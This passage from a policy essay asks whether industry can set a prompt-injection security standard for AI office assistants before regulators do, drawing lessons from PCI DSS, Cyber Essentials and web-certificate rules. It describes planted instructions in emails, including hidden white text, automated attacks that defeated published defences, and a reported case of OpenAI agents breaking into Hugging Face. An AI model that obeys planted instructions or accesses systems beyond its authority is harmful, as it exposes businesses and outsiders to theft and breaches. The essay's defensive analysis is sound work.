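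Other evidence supports this. In a 2015 test that Pye Tait Consulting cite, the controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, while none were dealt with without the controls. St James's Place, a financial company, asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get the Plus certificate and saw about 80% fewer security incidents, according to the NCSC. Self-selection is less of a worry there because the company asked the firms to get certified. However, the company gave the figure for a promotional brochure, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many incidents would have stopped anyway.

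Only 1.1% of applicants fail the questionnaire for the basic Cyber Essentials certificate. Many fix their faults first with help from their assessor, which is good for security. Marl International, which makes LED lighting, assessed itself and found it already had about 90% of what it needed. Only the outside tests for Cyber Essentials Plus turned up things that "weren't quite right". Certificates for managing security don't ensure that the Cyber Essentials controls are in place either. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five controls.

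### Web certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file confirming that it controls its web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. Any authority that browsers trust can issue one for almost any site, so a careless authority endangers other authorities' customers as well as its own.

Certificate authorities and browser makers formed the CA/Browser Forum in 2005 and adopted common rules for all public website certificates, the Baseline Requirements, in November 2011. They were already drafting the rules in the summer of 2011, when an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar had passed its audits. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and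 it was bankrupt within weeks.

Authorities comply because of that power. They cannot sell certificates that set off a warning in Chrome or Safari. Browser makers have used this power against large companies too. After repeated failures at Symantec, then one of the biggest authorities, Google withdrew Chrome's trust in its certificates in stages during 2018 to give websites time to replace them. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust.

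Browser makers can also act without the Forum's agreement. In 2019 the certificate authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Apple then announced that Safari would reject certificates issued from September 2020 if they lasted longer than 398 days, and the industry followed. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 47 in 2029. A short life limits how long a thief can use a stolen certificate, just as an expiry time limits how long a thief can use an assistant's stolen access token.

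This case has the best evidence of compliance, because outsiders can check the certificates themselves. Since 2018 Chrome has required authorities to enter new certificates in public logs, and free software tests each one against the rules. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, a 2018 study by Deepak Kumar and colleagues, found that the share of certificates with errors fell from 12% in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017. Most of those errors were in the format of a certificate and were not signs of fraud, so the study shows that authorities learned to follow the rules but not how many attacks the rules prevented.

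The EU's eIDAS regulation, which has applied since July 2016, includes rules for one kind of website certificate, and a 2024 revision requires browsers to recognise certificates of that kind. Hundreds of security researchers had objected to the proposal, fearing that it would stop browser makers from rejecting a certificate authority they considered unsafe. A law that follows an industry standard can therefore weaken it as well as support it.

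### How long before the law?

The table counts from the adoption or publication of each standard to the date a law on the subject took effect.

| Standard | Who wrote it | Time to write | Published | Law in effect | Interval | What the law made compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Card networks | About 3 years after Visa's own programme | December 2004 | Minnesota, August 2007 | 2 years 8 months | Limits on storing card data |
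| PCI DSS | Card networks | As above | December 2004 | Nevada, January 2010 | 5 years 1 month | The whole standard |
| UK device code | Government | 2 years after Mirai | October 2018 | UK, April 2024 | 5 years 6 months | Versions of 3 of the 13 guidelines |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | European standards body | 20 months after the code | June 2020 | UK, April 2024 | 3 years 10 months | 4 provisions |
| Cyber Essentials | Government, with industry advice | Not known | June 2014 | None by late 2026 | More than 12 years | Nothing, though some public contracts require it |
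| Baseline Requirements | Certificate authorities and browser makers | 6 years after the Forum began | November 2011 | EU, July 2016 | 4 years 8 months | Separate rules for one kind of certificate |

In each case the standard came before the national or European law listed, usually by several years. But industry wrote only two of the four on its own. A government wrote the other two, the device code and Cyber Essentials, so they don't show industry setting standards before government acted. The order also depends on the place, since California signed its law on default passwords before Britain published a voluntary code.

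These four are also well known because they lasted. A fair sample would include forgotten industry codes that few companies followed, and would probably make voluntary standards look less effective.

### What the effective cases share

The web rules have the strongest record, and the device code, in its voluntary years, had the weakest. The clearest difference is that browser makers could shut out a certificate authority that broke the rules, but nobody had that power over device manufacturers. Cyber Essentials is in between because a government department can refuse a contract to a company without a certificate, but most small companies never bid for government contracts.

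The power to exclude companies works only if its holder is willing to use it. Card networks earn money from every purchase, so cutting off a big retailer reduces their own revenue. After the Heartland theft, Visa removed the company from its list of compliant processors but let it keep processing payments, and restored it to the list within two months. Browser makers don't make their money from selling certificates, which probably makes it easier for them to be strict.

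The rules also have to be precise enough to test, and compliance has to be tested continuously. Anyone can check at any time whether a certificate is valid for more than 200 days. Cyber Essentials requires security updates within 14 days, which an assessor can check, but only once a year. PCI DSS also has many testable requirements, but its weakness was that months passed between assessments.

The three more effective standards all change regularly. The networks' standards council has revised PCI DSS about every two or three years, and the NCSC reviews the Cyber Essentials controls every year. The April 2026 revision requires companies to describe any part of their network they leave out of the assessment, according to IASME's *Important Update*. The British device regulations, by contrast, refer to the June 2020 version of ETSI's standard, which ETSI has since replaced.

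### Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

When the card networks wrote PCI DSS, shops could already protect card numbers by encrypting them or not storing them. Default passwords could be fixed by giving each device its own. Parameterised queries were a known and reliable remedy for SQL injection, which let thieves into Heartland. The standards had to get companies to use these fixes. No one knows how to make a language model ignore every planted instruction, so a standard can't require companies to do that.

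The known fixes also kept working. A camera with its own strong password is still safe from Mirai's list of default passwords. An AI assistant's resistance to manipulation can disappear without any change to the product, as it did when a stronger automated attacker beat Gemini 4 Argon in scenarios where a weaker one had failed every time. Shops fell out of compliance with PCI DSS because they neglected their controls, but an accounts office could maintain all of its controls and still find that its assistant's test result from last year no longer holds.

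GCHQ could choose five controls because it had investigated enough attacks to see what would have stopped them. Nobody has a comparable record for assistants, since companies often don't notice a prompt injection or can't reproduce it afterwards. A committee choosing controls now would have to rely mostly on laboratory tests.

The comparison does hold for controls outside the model. Minnesota's ban on storing card security codes works because a thief can't steal a code that the shop hasn't kept. Similarly, an attacker can't use an assistant to change bank details that it has no permission to edit. An assessor can check that either rule is being followed without predicting what an attacker will try. But the ban barely inconveniences shops, because they have no use for a security code after a sale, whereas removing the assistant's permission means the clerk has to do some of its work.

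## Can industry set an effective standard before regulators impose one?

Industry has arguably already beaten regulators to publishing a standard. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The audit firm Schellman, which works with AIUC, calls it the first security, safety and reliability standard of its kind. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, likely to be the first law to set detailed cybersecurity requirements for the accounts assistant, doesn't fully apply until December 2027.

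If winning means wide adoption, industry's success is much less certain. Only 5% of British businesses say they have a Cyber Essentials certificate, 12 years after that scheme began. A standard for AI assistants could spread faster among vendors, because a few large ones supply much of the market. But each office would still have to decide for itself which fields to protect and who approves changes.

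Proof that a standard reduces losses will almost certainly come after the law, because the last group of suppliers in the staggered study described earlier would start 18 months after the first. A laboratory could test products with the required controls on and off well before December 2027, and those results are probably the best evidence industry can have by then. Regulators' rules will take effect even though regulators are unlikely to have better evidence.

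### Four views on who should go first

People who want industry to lead point to its expertise and speed. Researchers at AI developers wrote much of the best work on how defences fail, and a private group can revise its tests in months, whereas the European Commission requested its AI standards in 2023 and is still waiting for the one on cybersecurity. Rune Kvist, co-founder of AIUC, which sells both insurance and standards, told Fortune (2025) that "Insurance & standards go hand-in-hand", because an insurer can require a company to take certain steps before it gets a certificate. Jim Reavis says buyers "need a clear way to identify providers" that develop and govern agents responsibly, and the Cloud Security Alliance, which he runs, has a registry of such providers.

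The best-known recent call for regulation came from OpenAI. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". Since then, some of its own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The break-ins and the share sale both gave OpenAI reason to look responsible, though it may also have changed its mind for the reasons it stated.

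Lehane wants the federal rules to cover only the "handful" of laboratories that build the most capable systems, so the rules probably wouldn't limit what an office assistant can edit. The general case for regulation applies more widely, because vendors and their customers decide how secure an assistant is but other people may bear the losses, and because voluntary promises are easy to drop when a competitor is cheaper. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must.

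CSIS, a Washington think tank, favours combining public and private rules, and cites American fire codes as an example. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and private bodies still write the model codes. States and cities turn those codes into law, and insurers charge according to how strictly each community enforces them. For AI, CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers and speed up the standards they would check against. California moved in this direction when its governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent assessors and auditors, the same day OpenAI endorsed them. Lehane partly agrees with this approach, since he says industry standards should "complement—not replace" federal safeguards. The arrangement uses the strengths of both sides, but the law may have to wait for the standard, as it has in Europe.

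There is good evidence that it is too early for either industry or regulators to set a standard, though few people say so outright. Sasha Romanosky, who studies cybersecurity and insurance at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters in *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* that the industry is "still discovering" how agents work and what controls will contain them. The Institute for Security and Technology objects in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI's proposed federal framework depends on dangerous capabilities that "lack agreed evaluation methods". It wants the terms defined, which isn't the same as wanting delay. Nasr and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because a standard written in early 2025 might well have required one of the 12 defences they later broke, and companies would have had to keep paying for it.

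That is a good reason to leave particular filters and training methods out of a standard, but it hardly justifies delaying a rule that an assistant may not change a stored account number based on an email.

### Who pays when the assistant is fooled?

Suppose the accounts office owes a builder €60,000, and a forged change of bank details sends the money to a thief. The office normally still owes the builder, so it bears the loss, while its vendor probably bears very little. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other model developers offer similar terms, according to CSIS. If the office's vendor uses the same terms and charges €2,400 a year, it can lose at most €2,400.

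Suppose an authorisation gate would cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 2% to 1%. It would save the office an average of €600 a year, but save the vendor at most €24. If the gate costs the vendor €100 a year for each customer, it is worth building, but the vendor loses money unless it can charge more. An office that understood the risk would pay the extra €100. In this case the market could supply the gate without a law, provided the office can tell which products have a good one.

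Better information doesn't help when the loss falls on someone outside the deal, a problem economists call an externality. Suppose a manipulated assistant leaks the bank details of a company's freelance cleaners, who lose €10,000 between them, while the company loses nothing. A control that lowers the yearly chance of this by one percentage point saves the cleaners €100 a year on average. The control is worth having if it costs €80 a year, but neither the company nor the vendor has a financial reason to pay for it. Data protection fines change that calculation somewhat, but only if someone traces the leak back to the assistant.

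Outsiders also have little bargaining power after an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the incident. Nobody had manipulated those agents with planted text, but the victim of a manipulated assistant could be in the same position.

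Liability law could make vendors pay for more of the harm, but the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, but only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, so the office couldn't use them to recover its €60,000.

The case for regulation is therefore much stronger for leaks that hurt outsiders than for thefts from the company that chose the assistant.

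### A market in which buyers can't see the gate

The accounts office can compare two assistants' prices in a minute, but it can't see whether either one tracks where an account number came from. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't judge quality, good products can be driven out of a market.

Suppose a secure assistant is worth €50 a month to the office and costs its vendor €42 to supply, while an insecure one is worth €30 and costs €25. If half the products on sale are secure but buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most €40, the average value. The vendor of the secure product can't cover its costs at that price, so it drops the gate or leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only insecure products remain, the price falls to €30, and nobody sells a secure assistant even though the office would have paid €45 for one.

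A certificate solves this only if insecure products can't get it. Both vendors could probably get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers management, so it wouldn't help buyers tell them apart. AIUC-1 has more promise because certified companies face staged attacks every quarter. Buyers still have to check which tools, data and model version the audit covered, because a certificate for the agent in general might not apply to the agent as set up in their accounts office.

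AIUC writes the standard, runs the attack tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave inflated ratings to many mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on any agent they had wrongly certified. That is a real incentive to be careful, but only when the certified company buys its insurance from AIUC. Publishing the number of products that fail would do more to reassure a sceptical buyer.

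The case for industry is fairly good here, because a private certificate can give buyers the information they lack. But a law could require vendors to publish comparable test results, including bad ones, which they are unlikely to do voluntarily.

### Who shapes the standard?

Critics close to the White House say OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The charge doesn't fit Lehane's proposal very well. He would exempt start-ups and small developers, so the proposal wouldn't directly impose costs on a small company that sells accounting assistants. Large laboratories might still benefit if customers treated a federal assessment as a mark of quality.

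Large vendors are more likely to shape an access standard by leaving requirements out. A committee made up mostly of vendors might require each agent to have its own identity, which their products already provide, but leave the tracking of untrusted values to a later edition. The members could do this in good faith, believing that a tracking requirement was premature. The Institute for Security and Technology has a similar concern about OpenAI's federal plan, under which the government's AI centre would develop evaluation methods "in conjunction with the firms being measured".

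Regulation doesn't remove this problem, since many of the experts who write Europe's harmonised standards work for industry. More buyers and testers on the committees would help. Pillsbury advises financial companies to take part early in NIST's work. Their participation would serve the public too, because banks use assistants and would bear some of the losses from weak rules.

Industry could also produce too many standards. If several certificates look alike to buyers, a vendor can choose the one that is easiest to get. John Bautista, a lawyer who helped create AIUC-1, told Fortune that "companies need one clear standard that pulls it all together", but promoters of other standards would presumably want that one standard to be theirs.

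Some standards have begun to consolidate. The Cloud Security Alliance now recognises AIUC-1 certificates in its own registry. If every large customer sends a different questionnaire, big assistant vendors may push for a single set of rules, like the one the card networks adopted. In Europe, a standard that the Commission cites in the Official Journal has an advantage that private standards can't match. The formats systems use to exchange permissions probably need to converge soon. Competing attack tests do less harm than competing formats, because nobody yet knows which test best predicts real losses.

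### Would a disaster bring a hasty law?

Governments can restrict AI quickly by executive action. According to *What Should Be Done*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the US administration cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 because of security fears, and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who writes the newsletter, complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. The restrictions were about what attackers could do with the models, but a large theft through office assistants might lead to similar orders.

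Legislation usually takes longer, even after a shock. The Hugging Face attack led to OpenAI's call for rules and a voluntary accord, but California had been working on SB 813 and AB 1405 since 2025. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in March 2022, ten months after ransomware shut down a major American fuel pipeline. Four years later, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the term "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

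An urgent law can therefore pass with its central terms undefined, and somebody has to define them. If a tested rule about account numbers already existed, legislators could adopt it. Otherwise they might ban assistants from accounts offices altogether, or require "appropriate safeguards" and leave the courts to decide what that means. This is a reason for industry to write down what it knows now, even if part of the standard will need replacing.

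### What insurers have done

A voluntary standard needs someone who can refuse to do business with companies that ignore it. Cyber insurers already do this. They typically require multi-factor logins, software that detects attacks on employees' computers, and backups that nobody can alter, according to TechTarget's *6 things to check in your cyber insurance policy fine print*. They may also want evidence that a company closes former employees' accounts, and may dispute a claim if those accounts were left open.

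Many insurers have started by limiting their coverage of AI. CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 and confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for agents. Hinton (2026) reports that RAND found most insurers neither cover nor exclude AI explicitly, and that RAND had no data on how many use the new exclusions (*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*).

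Reuters gives a more reassuring account, in which cyber insurers are mostly clarifying existing policies. The two accounts are compatible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), exclusions have spread mainly in general and management liability policies, while leading cyber insurers have been adding explicit AI cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, says insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, 2026).

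The accounts office's cyber policy may well not cover the stolen €60,000. Such policies usually cover theft by an intruder, but the assistant used valid credentials. Some insurers cover fraudulent payment instructions, but Infosecurity Magazine warns that even then a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only a tenth of that on an AI claim.

Cowbell, an American insurer, plans to sell small businesses a policy for AI agents from 1 January 2027. The policy could cover misdirected transactions when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. But the accounts assistant had permission to edit suppliers, so an insurer could argue that the assistant stayed within its authority. A written rule that only a clerk may change bank details would make the claim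 much easier to settle. The insurer could also require that rule before selling the policy.

Some insurers have begun to set conditions. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI, according to CSIS, and AIUC combines certification with coverage of up to $50 million. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that AIUC profits when companies worry about uninsured agents.

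A CSIS report cites evidence that cyber insurance regulated badly, even though the report calls it "the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology". Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. An insurer that required a gate for every protected field could lose customers to one that required only a signature.

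Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, and think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated. They may well be right about the size of the market, but cyber insurance grew without insurers strictly enforcing standards. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Insurers are therefore unlikely to make a standard for assistants nearly universal before December 2027, although they could push some larger customers towards one.

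### Buyers and platforms

Large buyers could act sooner. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's security chief, published an open letter urging software suppliers to put security ahead of new features. One of his examples was an AI calendar tool connected to a company's email. A bank of that size could make a test for forged bank details a condition of its contracts, and a vendor would probably use the same test for its smaller customers. Such contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many buyers already ask for a similar test.

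Governments can use their purchasing in the same way, as Britain did with Cyber Essentials. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, began giving priority to AI assistants in August 2025. Its security requirements draw on NIST's SP 800-53, but NIST hasn't yet written its planned overlay for agents. FedRAMP can exclude a product, but it doesn't yet have a rule from NIST that would catch the cleaning invoice.

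The largest cloud companies mostly offer controls and let customers decide whether to use them. In late 2025 Microsoft introduced separate identities for agents, and AWS previewed rules that check an agent's tool calls outside the model. These products make a standard easier to follow, but an office can still run its assistant with them turned off.

App stores and mail providers can be stricter because they control access to customers' data. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to get permission before sharing personal data with outside AI services. This rule protects privacy, but it wouldn't stop an assistant that has permission from following a planted instruction.

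Google's control over access to Gmail comes closest to the power that browser makers have over certificate authorities. An outside application that reads people's Gmail and handles the messages on its own servers generally has to pass an independent security assessment every year, and Google can cut off an application that doesn't. The assessment grew out of tests for ordinary web applications. Google could add a test that uses an email with instructions hidden in white type, and refuse mailbox access to any assistant that followed them.
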